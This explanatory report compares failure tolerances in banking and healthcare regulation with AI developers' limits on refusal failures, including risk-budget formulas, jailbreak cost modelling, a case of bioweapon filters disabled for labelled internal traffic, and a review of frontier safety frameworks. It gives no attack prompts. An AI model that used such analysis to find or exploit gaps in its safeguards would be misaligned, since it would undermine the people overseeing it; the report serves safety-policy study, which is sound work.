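The choice also depends on who pays for the fraud. A provider that bears the fraud losses and earns 0.3% on each sale would lose only €30,000 in fees from the abandoned purchases, so it would prefer to check every payment. The shops would accept more fraud in exchange for more sales if someone else paid for it. If only one of them sets the tolerance, it probably won't be the best choice for the whole group.

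This reasoning depends on the bank being able to reverse or repay the loss. Someone who gets €500 back the next day has been inconvenienced, and the bank can reasonably compare the cost of that inconvenience with the cost of the checks. The comparison is harder to justify when the victim can't be fully compensated, or when one failure could exhaust the money available for repayment.

### How bank supervisors treat language models

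Banks have long supervised statistical models as well, such as those that score loan applicants. From 2011, US guidance set out how banks should develop, test and monitor these models. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, clarified that this guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions themselves. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to cover. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, even for the models it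 covers.

Banks still have to manage the risks of language models under their other obligations. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these systems. In April, the agencies announced plans to ask the public how they should approach banks' use of AI.

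State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published their own material in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents as well as more advanced systems. It applies to uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

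Its main principle is that the strength of the controls should depend on what happens if a system fails. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC notes that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework's example method sorts uses into four tiers, based partly on how serious a decision is and whether the bank can reverse it. Real-time credit decisions fall into the highest tier, and messages that an AI agent sends to customers on its own initiative into the second.

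None of these documents appears to set a maximum failure rate for a bank's chatbot. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners shouldn't require banks to define a separate AI risk appetite, or how much AI risk they are willing to take. A bank can set its own numerical limit, but chatbots have no equivalent of the 0.13% for card fraud.

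Supervisors seem more concerned with whether banks can control and stop these systems. US supervisors are asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they can shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption. The FDIC is asking how its examiners can distinguish unsafe use of new technology from well-controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

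It is partly reasonable that banks have no common limit on failure rates, because the same rate can have very different costs. Suppose a chatbot answers 500,000 questions about fees in a month and gets 0.2% of them wrong, and each error costs the customer $15 on average. The bank owes 1,000 customers a total of $15,000. If an AI agent reviews 50,000 payments that the bank has stopped as suspicious and wrongly releases 0.2% of them, at $3,000 each, thieves get $300,000 that the bank may never recover.

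Even the chatbot's errors are reversible only if the bank can find the people affected. Legal 500 reports that the OCC framework suggests identifying every customer affected by an AI error, assessing each person's harm and independently checking that the bank has remedied the harm. If the bank in the example refunded only the 5% of customers who complained, the other 950 would not get their money back.

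## How healthcare decides which failures to tolerate

A hospital can't undo a death the way a bank can refund stolen money. Healthcare still tolerates some failures, because withholding every treatment that might hurt someone would leave many more people ill. Manufacturers and regulators weigh how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how much good the product does. They seldom set a single acceptable failure rate for different uses.

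### Medical devices: the manufacturer sets the limit

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It sets out a procedure but leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The table applies the procedure to an imaginary infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse types in.

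| Step | Infusion pump |
|---|---|
| Set acceptability criteria | Serious injuries in at most one in a million infusions |
| Identify the hazard | Too much of the drug |
| Trace the sequence of events | A nurse types 50 instead of 5 and doesn't notice, and the patient gets ten times the dose |
| Estimate probability and severity | A serious injury in one infusion in 200,000 |
| Compare with the criteria | Five times the limit, so the pump needs a control |
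| Control the risk | The pump rejects rates above a maximum for each drug |
| Estimate the residual risk | A serious injury in one infusion in 20 million |
| Weigh benefit against risk | The pump's benefits to patients clearly outweigh what remains |

The probability comes from two parts. P₁ is the chance that the patient is exposed to the hazard, and P₂ is the chance that the exposure causes harm. If nurses type the wrong rate once in 10,000 infusions and miss half of those mistakes, P₁ is one in 20,000. If one overdose in ten causes a serious injury, then

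P₁ × P₂ = 1/20,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

A maximum rate that catches 99% of the remaining mistakes reduces this to one in 20 million. The manufacturer has to consider a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. It also has to check whether a control creates new risks. For example, a maximum rate could block a correct high dose in an emergency, much as a strict refusal policy blocks harmless requests.

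A manufacturer that can't practically reduce a risk to the limit may still sell the device if it shows that the benefits outweigh the risk. A one in 200,000 chance of serious injury could be acceptable for a pump that keeps dying patients alive but not for a cosmetic device. The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

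A company that sets its own limits has an incentive to make them lenient. But regulators can challenge its reasoning, and under the standard, the company should consider the law, comparable products and the concerns of the people affected.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Engineers can measure how often a valve wears out by testing many valves. A software bug, however, gives the same wrong result whenever certain conditions occur, and a million successful tests reveal little about it if none recreates those conditions. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, therefore requires manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they classify the software.

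Suppose that a bug could make an infusion pump run ten times too fast. The manufacturer has to assume that the bug will occur, even if its tests suggest a one-in-a-million chance, and consider what else would have to go wrong for a patient to be harmed. If a separate mechanical limiter would stop the overdose and fails once in 10,000 uses, the manufacturer can use that figure to estimate the probability of harm. If it can't estimate the probability of the other events, it has to judge the risk by severity alone.

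IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes. Class A software can't create an unacceptable risk, given the safeguards outside the software. A failure of Class B software could cause a minor injury, and one of Class C software could cause a serious injury or death. Class C requires the most thorough design and testing. The severity of a possible failure therefore determines how carefully the manufacturer must work, and no one sets a target failure rate.

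This assumption can make a manufacturer spend money guarding against failures that would never have happened. But it also prevents the manufacturer from dismissing a deadly failure by citing a probability that nobody can check.

### Sterile instruments: one in a million

Sterilisation is one of the few areas of healthcare with a fixed numerical limit on failure. Under the European standard EN 556-1, a manufacturer that sterilises a device in its final packaging can label it sterile only if the calculated chance of a living microbe on it is at most one in a million. Specialists call this chance the sterility assurance level. US practice allows one in a thousand for some devices that touch only unbroken skin.

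By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test about three million devices without finding a microbe to show this directly. It would also ruin them for sale, and the laboratory would accidentally contaminate some of them. Manufacturers instead measure how quickly microbes die and extend the trend. If D is the time it takes to kill 90% of them, the expected number of survivors after t minutes is

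N(t) = N(0) × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose that a test starts with a million heat-resistant spores and that D is 2 minutes.

| Minutes | Expected survivors | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | counted |
| 8 | 100 | counted |
| 10 | 10 | counted |
| 12 | 1 | about the limit of counting |
| 24 | 0.000001 | calculated |

A common way to set a sterilization cycle for medical devices is to find one that leaves no survivors among a million spores, then run it for twice as long. This usually leaves a wide safety margin, because most devices start with far fewer microbes, and those microbes are easier to kill.

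The calculation assumes that microbes keep dying at the same rate, that the heat reaches every part of every device, and that no microbe is much tougher than the test spores. If one spore in the million had a D of 6 minutes, it would add only 0.01 expected survivors at 12 minutes, too few to notice beside the one expected from the rest. At 24 minutes it would have a one in 10,000 chance of being alive, a hundred times the limit. Microbiologists trust the extrapolation because they have spent many decades studying how spores die and because manufacturers monitor the conditions in each cycle. Forecasts of a language model's rarest failures rely on a similar extrapolation, with much less evidence that the trend continues.

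### Infections from screened blood

Blood services also calculate a risk that is too small to count directly. Their tests can miss an infection if a donor caught it only days earlier, a time known as the window period. The chance that a donation falls in this period is roughly the rate of new infections among donors multiplied by the length of the period. If two donors in 100,000 catch HIV each year and the tests miss it for the first nine days, the risk is

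2/100,000 × 9/365 ≈ 1 in 2 million

Estimates for the American Red Cross, published in 2020, put the risk per donation at about one in 1 million for hepatitis B, one in 1.6 million for HIV and one in 2 million for hepatitis C. The risk depends on the donors as well as the tests, so it differs between countries and can change if a virus starts spreading faster among donors.

These numbers are the risk that remains after donor questionnaires and several layers of testing, and no regulator chose them as targets. Doctors accept them because patients who need blood are usually in much greater danger without it. To keep the risk low, blood services also pay for genetic tests for viruses in donated blood, which economic studies have estimated to cost millions of dollars per year of healthy life gained, far more than health systems normally pay. One reason is that thousands of patients caught HIV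 from blood products in the 1980s, and the public expects services to prevent a repeat almost regardless of cost.

### Screening: choosing between two mistakes

Choosing the threshold for a screening test means balancing missed cases against false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, and a blood test gives everyone a score. A doctor sends anyone who scores above the threshold for further tests. The table shows the results for three thresholds. Its last three columns show the total harm, counted in false alarms, if a missed case is 10, 50 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

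| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 99 | **499** | 2,099 | 4,099 |
| Middle | 20 | 495 | 695 | **1,495** | 2,495 |
| Low | 5 | 1,485 | 1,535 | 1,735 | **1,985** |

Each threshold is best for one of the three ratios, shown in bold, even though the test and the people are the same. A doctor therefore can't choose a threshold from the test's error rates alone, and also has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

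There is a simple rule behind the table. If a missed case is R times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should follow up anyone whose chance of having the disease is above

1 / (1 + R)

For R = 50, that is about 2%. Moving from the high to the middle threshold is worth doing, because it sends another 416 people for tests and 20 of them, or 4.8%, have the disease. Moving on to the low threshold isn't worth doing, because only 1.5% of the 1,005 people it adds have the disease.

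The best threshold also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 people in 10,000 had it, moving from the high to the middle threshold would find two more cases for about 400 false alarms, so the high threshold would be better at R = 50. England's bowel cancer screening programme, for example, long used a threshold of 120 micrograms of blood pigment per gram of stool. Patients with symptoms are more likely to have cancer, and the national guideline recommends referring them from 10 micrograms. The supply of colonoscopies also limits how low the screening threshold can go, since each false alarm uses an appointment.

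### Drug harms that trials miss

International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people take a new long-term drug for a non-fatal condition before it is approved. If the drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, there is only a 14% chance that any of those 1,500 people will be harmed. If a case occurs, the researchers may attribute it to chance. Approval therefore always leaves some uncertainty about rare harms.

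Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will suffer the harm, and some of their doctors will report it. Regulators search these reports for unusual patterns. Suppose liver failure makes up 40 of 2,000 reports about one drug, or 2%, but only 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. This fourfold difference is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the drug is responsible, because doctors may prescribe the drug to people whose livers are already damaged. It doesn't show how often people who take the drug suffer liver failure either, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

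Researchers can then compare health records. If 60 of 500,000 users had liver failure, compared with 10 of 500,000 similar people who didn't take the drug, the drug probably caused about 50 of the cases, or one case per 10,000 users.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, is an example of how this works. In trials before its US approval in August 1998, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. One of 4,633 unvaccinated infants also developed it, so the difference could easily have been chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. Health officials suspended vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one in 10,000. The makers of the next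 two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

Doctors accept a much higher risk with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia. In early US monitoring, just under 1% of patients developed a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Clozapine stayed on the market because it helps many patients when other drugs don't, and because regular blood tests usually catch the problem in time. The US Food and Drug Administration ended its monitoring programme for the drug only in 2025. RotaShield's risk was almost a hundred times lower, but the vaccine went to healthy infants in the US, where rotavirus rarely killed. The same risk could have been worth taking in poorer countries, where the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year.

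### A therapy chatbot before the FDA's advisers

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

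The patient in the example had repeatedly refused to see a therapist, so the alternative to the chatbot might have been no therapy. The committee saw benefits in wider and earlier access to care, but worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and changes in the model's behaviour after approval. FDA staff proposed applying ISO 14971 to such products, with a missed crisis as one of the hazards.

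FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They considered over-the-counter sale much riskier than prescription, and a chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions without a clinician the riskiest of all. They wanted much stronger evidence for use in children and adolescents. The committee did not propose a maximum failure rate.

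The committee also wanted trials to report how often a chatbot misses a safety problem. A normal trial can't measure this precisely. If 200 people use the chatbot, ten of them have a suicidal crisis, and it recognises all ten, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 crises, all recognised, or 6,000 participants if 5% of them have one. At the meeting, researchers from MIT proposed using simulated patients, which can supply many more test cases, but a chatbot may handle simulated crises better than real ones.

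Speakers disagreed about the evidence. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College presented a randomised trial of his team's chatbot, Therabot, in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. But his team monitored all the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial doesn't show how safe Therabot would be on its own. The trial also compared Therabot users with people on a waiting list, a design the committee considered weak because people who know they are waiting may improve less than they otherwise would.

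### How often chatbots give unsafe answers

Jacobson argued against expecting perfection from therapy chatbots and compared them with self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested how therapists and commercial therapy chatbots replied to statements suggesting problems such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time and the chatbots less than 60%. Only 16 therapists took part, and neither figure describes a typical conversation because the prompts covered difficult moments.

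In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3. The 95% interval around Claude's 5% runs from about 2.5% to 9%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

These rates are much higher than those for sterile devices or screened blood, but they measure how often chatbots give bad answers, not how often patients are injured. In ISO 14971 terms, they help to estimate P₁, the chance of exposure. P₂, the chance that exposure leads to harm, depends on whether the person believes the answer, acts on it and has anyone nearby who would notice the mistake. P₂ may be higher for the many people who use chatbots alone than for a doctor who can check the same chatbot's answers.

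### What the FDA proposed next

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as a request for comments, not as guidance or a change in policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates each function of a device on one scale for how independently it acts and another for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

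Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Recommending hydrocortisone, a mild steroid, for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. A function may also be rated riskier if it is meant for patients rather than clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output.

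The paper also treats excessive caution, including refusing too much, as a failure. A chatbot that sent every patient to an emergency department would never miss an emergency, but the needless visits would count as harm. The suggested tests include adversarial prompts and long conversations that drift away from the device's purpose.

Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, companies would set their pass marks before testing. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would require. The discussion paper therefore gives companies no maximum rate of unsafe answers.

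The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their devices closely afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, favours this because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued that companies should deal with changes in a model's behaviour before approval rather than leave them to later monitoring.

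In one form of monitoring described in the paper, clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, or 100 in total. Clinicians who read 1,000 conversations at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one of these. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000. Patients could report others, but they may not realise that the advice they got was bad.

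### State bans and a numerical limit in Utah

Patients, clinicians and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could still be months or years away. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one narrow device from UpDoc that uses a language model in December 2025. The model handles the conversation, but the device follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it.

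GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published on 20 November 2026, reports that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Even so, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked one for mental health advice in 2025.

Some US states have decided to tolerate no failures of this kind. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025. A ban prevents harm from the products it covers, but it removes any benefit to people who, like the patient in the FDA's example, won't see a therapist.

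No regulator appears to have set an acceptable rate of unsafe answers for health chatbots in general. Utah has come closest, with a limit for one narrow use. In October 2026 it announced a pilot in which Nolla Health uses AI to score photographs of patients' faces and prescribe acne creams. According to Holland & Knight, physicians review every prescription at first and at least 10% by the final phase. To move to the next phase, the system must reach 95% concordance (presumably agreement with the physicians) and miss no "hard stops" (presumably reasons not to prescribe at all).

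Utah's two limits allow less severe errors to happen more often. They permit some disagreement over which cream to use but no missed danger signs. Even if physicians checked 300 prescriptions and found no missed hard stops, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the final phase, if they reviewed a random 10% of prescriptions, any one missed hard stop would have a 90% chance of escaping review.

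## How tolerances for refusal failures are set

No regulator appears to have set a maximum failure rate for refusals, so a developer that wants a limit has to choose its own. One way is to decide how much harm is tolerable and work backwards to a failure rate.

### A risk budget

Suppose people make N harmful attempts a year, a share r of them end in a refusal failure, and each failure leads to serious harm with probability u. The expected number of harmful outcomes a year is N × r × u. If the developer will tolerate at most H, the tolerable failure rate is

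r = H / (N × u)

Here u should count only harm that the person wouldn't have caused without the model's answer. If the developer tolerates one harmful outcome a century (H = 0.01), people make a million attempts a year, and one failure in 10,000 leads to harm, then

r = 0.01 / (1,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 1 in 10,000

The hardest number to estimate is u, because nobody has observed enough people acting on dangerous answers. Tests of models' biology knowledge don't settle its value. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach top scores on the published benchmarks, which leave out so much of real laboratory work that the scores are hard to interpret. The table shows the results if u is 100 times lower or higher than in the example. The last column applies the rule of three.

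| Chance that a failure leads to harm, u | Tolerable failure rate | Attempts without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If the developer aims for the middle row and the last row turns out to be true, it should expect one harmful outcome a year instead of one a century. Even if all three values of u are equally likely, the middle row is too lenient, because expected harm depends on the average of u. That average is about 1 in 300, mostly because of the highest value, so the tolerable failure rate is about 1 in 337,000.

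H should also be lower for worse harms. If a developer tolerates one expected death a year, H is 1 for a harm that kills one person, and the tolerable failure rate with the original N and u is 1%. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, H is 0.0001 and the tolerable rate is one in a million. Tolerances also add up across developers, so ten developers that each allow one harmful outcome a century together allow one a decade.

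### A budget for attackers who retry

The first budget counts failures but doesn't account for how they are distributed among attackers. Suppose 1,000 attackers make 1,000 attempts each, every attacker needs ten answers, and each of two models fails 100 times in the million attempts. The first model fails at random, so about 95 attackers get an answer and hardly any get more than two. With the second model, one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and gets all 100 answers. Both models meet the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 attempts, but only the second gives an attacker the ten answers they need.

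A better budget counts attackers instead of attempts:

expected harm = A × S(B) × u

A is the number of attackers, and S(B) is the chance that an attacker with budget B gets all the help they need. The probability u now applies to an attacker who has succeeded rather than to a single answer, so it is higher. With 1,000 attackers, a u of 1 in 100 and the same H of 0.01, S(B) can be at most 1 in 1,000. The second model only just meets this limit, while the first is far below it.

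The budget B can be money, time or accounts. If an attacker searches at random and finding a jailbreak costs C on average, then

S(B) ≈ 1 − e^(−B/C)

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attackers can spend $100 each, 90 can spend $1,000 each, nine can spend $10,000 each and one can spend $100,000. For the table, suppose also that each attacker searches separately and that one jailbreak gives that attacker all the answers they need.

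| Average cost of finding a jailbreak | Attackers who succeed | Harmful outcomes a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 878 | 8.8 |
| $500 | 251 | 2.5 |
| $5,000 | 43 | 0.43 |
| $50,000 | 6 | 0.06 |

Raising the average cost of a jailbreak from $50 to $5,000 cuts the number of successful attackers only about twentyfold, because some attackers with little money succeed by luck. To meet the limit of 0.01 harmful outcomes a year, the average cost would have to be about $360,000. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost for the two strongest models it tested was $14,200. About 18 attackers would succeed at that cost, so even finding no jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test would not show that a model meets the limit.

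Cost to break is still a better target than an average failure rate because it accounts for retries and for the value of a jailbreak that works repeatedly. It also reflects the effect of bans and identity checks, which make attacks more expensive without changing how the model answers any particular prompt. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for attackers sharing jailbreaks, so the developer also needs a limit on how long a published jailbreak keeps working.

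### What carries over from banking and healthcare

Capping attempts, as banks do with wrong PINs, also suits language models if new accounts are hard to get. The cap has to apply wherever people can use the model, because a cap in a chat app won't stop someone who can reach the model through another service without one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

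Developers can also set stricter limits for more serious harms, as EU law does for larger card payments. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Its filters are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and allow harmless work, such as debugging. They are also meant to block high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as writing exploits, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking. The filters allow many lower-risk requests but block a large share of them as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more refusals of harmless requests in exchange for fewer dangerous answers.

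Developers can also monitor language models after release, as health officials do with vaccines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse in seven areas that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. US health officials suspended the RotaShield vaccine after 15 reports of bowel blockages, but a developer can't wait for that many biological attacks before acting, so it has to treat successful jailbreaks as warnings even when no one gets hurt.

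Banks can pool losses from card fraud because they can predict the total and refund each customer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. This implies that the event itself would cost tens of trillions, more than any developer or insurer could pay.

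Banks can also rely on their failure rates changing fairly slowly. EU payment providers calculate their fraud rate over 90 days, but a new jailbreak can change a model's failure rate overnight. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 harmful attempts for 89 days. On the 90th day, someone publishes a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, and 1% of attempts use it. The failure rate that day is 76 times as high as before, but the 90-day average less than doubles.

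Failures of a model's safeguards are often related. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Thezvi explains that the traffic carried a label marking it as internal use.

A small gap like this can matter more than the quality of the filters. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of attacks with its filters on and 14% with them off. If 1% of attacks reach it without filters, the overall failure rate is 0.15%, fifteen times the rate with filters. Testing the filters more thoroughly would not reveal the problem. Banks also face defaults that happen together, as in a recession, but they have decades of data to help them estimate the size of the effect.

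### The criteria in use

Most companies' criteria are written arguments or judgements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI, the developer of Grok, and the coding company Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most. The table compares xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, three other companies' policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EU entries refer to the 2025 texts.

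| Framework | What it requires | Numerical limit on refusal failures |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | No known or easily found attack of the listed types works reliably for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | Yes, in FAR.AI's test: no attack may work on more than 75% of requests in a domain |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | The model rarely answers restricted requests | Yes: fewer than 1 in 20 |
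| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company publishes its assessment of the risks and explains whether the benefits justify them | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A company governance body accepts the argument that the model is safe enough | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer defines levels of risk in advance, adds a safety margin and accepts the remaining risk before going ahead | No |

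OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no number for how often such harm may happen.

xAI's limit is easy to check but quite loose for dangerous requests. In the first risk budget, a failure rate of 1 in 20 would lead to five harmful outcomes a year, 500 times the limit. It is also an average, so a model can meet it and still have universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5.

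### FAR.AI's minimum

Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to say how much protection is enough, because attackers differ and look for the weakest point. They consider a minimum much easier to define: a model should withstand widely available attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Version 1.0 of the standard covers attacks built from 67 techniques. Like FAR.AI's test, it leaves out adaptive attacks, which the researchers plan to add later.

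The standard therefore compares a model with the best current practice, not with a tolerable amount of harm, so a developer can't excuse a failure by saying that no defence exists. But if even the industry's best safeguards are too weak, a model can pass and still be too dangerous to release. Timm and colleagues say that failing shows a model lacks state-of-the-art protection, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is secure.

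Under the 75% cut-off, an attack that worked on 70% of biology requests would not count as a universal jailbreak, although an attacker could get most of the answers with it. Anthropic used a lower threshold in 2025, when it described the most worrying jailbreaks as those that get detailed and accurate answers to "the majority of questions within a domain".

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing. A shared minimum suits both purposes because an official can apply it without estimating u.

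### Anthropic's strong argument

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required safeguards that made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The company did not define "robust" as a failure rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapons. Part of the argument should be that jailbreaks can't reliably get around the safeguards for long. For new types of weapons, the safeguards should also hold against well-funded teams.

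These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. For known types of weapons, it commits to keeping its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. In the previous version of the policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

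Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve it too.

Another of Anthropic's goals was for its internal attacks to find jailbreaks better than participants in its bug bounty programmes could. Anthropic reports that the internal attacks matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. This is good evidence that the company has become better at finding jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how many remain. Bounty participants also may not be the strongest outside testers. Thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute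 was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

### What regulators ask for

The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it have to define measurable levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and leave a margin for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work. The safeguards also have to withstand jailbreak attempts. Developers set the limits themselves and have to justify them, as medical device manufacturers do under ISO 14971.

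US officials had no fixed criterion when they became worried about Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes their response as improvised and says they passed on their concerns informally. Anthropic could hardly have known in advance which jailbreak would lead the government to restrict the model. GovAI's report says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It proposes combining several kinds of evidence into "safeguard levels" that show which types of attacker a product can withstand.

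### Near-zero failure rates

The argument for a near-zero failure rate is strongest for mass-casualty weapons, where even a very small chance of success can mean many expected deaths. Timm and colleagues say that any universal jailbreak for such weapons is a reason to improve a model's safeguards.

Developers can't reduce the rate of refusal failures to zero. Davies and his team broke every leading model they tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would have blocked all of them. Testers would also struggle to confirm a rate close to zero.

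A near-zero failure rate also makes models less useful to biologists. GovAI's report recommends giving vetted researchers more access as models become more capable, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes a model's restrictions. A developer could then be very strict with anonymous users and still help a vaccine laboratory. But someone who steals or borrows a researcher's account would get the same access, so the developer would have to keep checking who is using each account.

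### Judging refusals by uplift

Another view is that refusals are one layer among several, and that a failure matters only as much as it helps an attacker. In the risk budget, this means paying as much attention to u as to r. Anthropic takes this approach in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores how much more a jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can find it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it.

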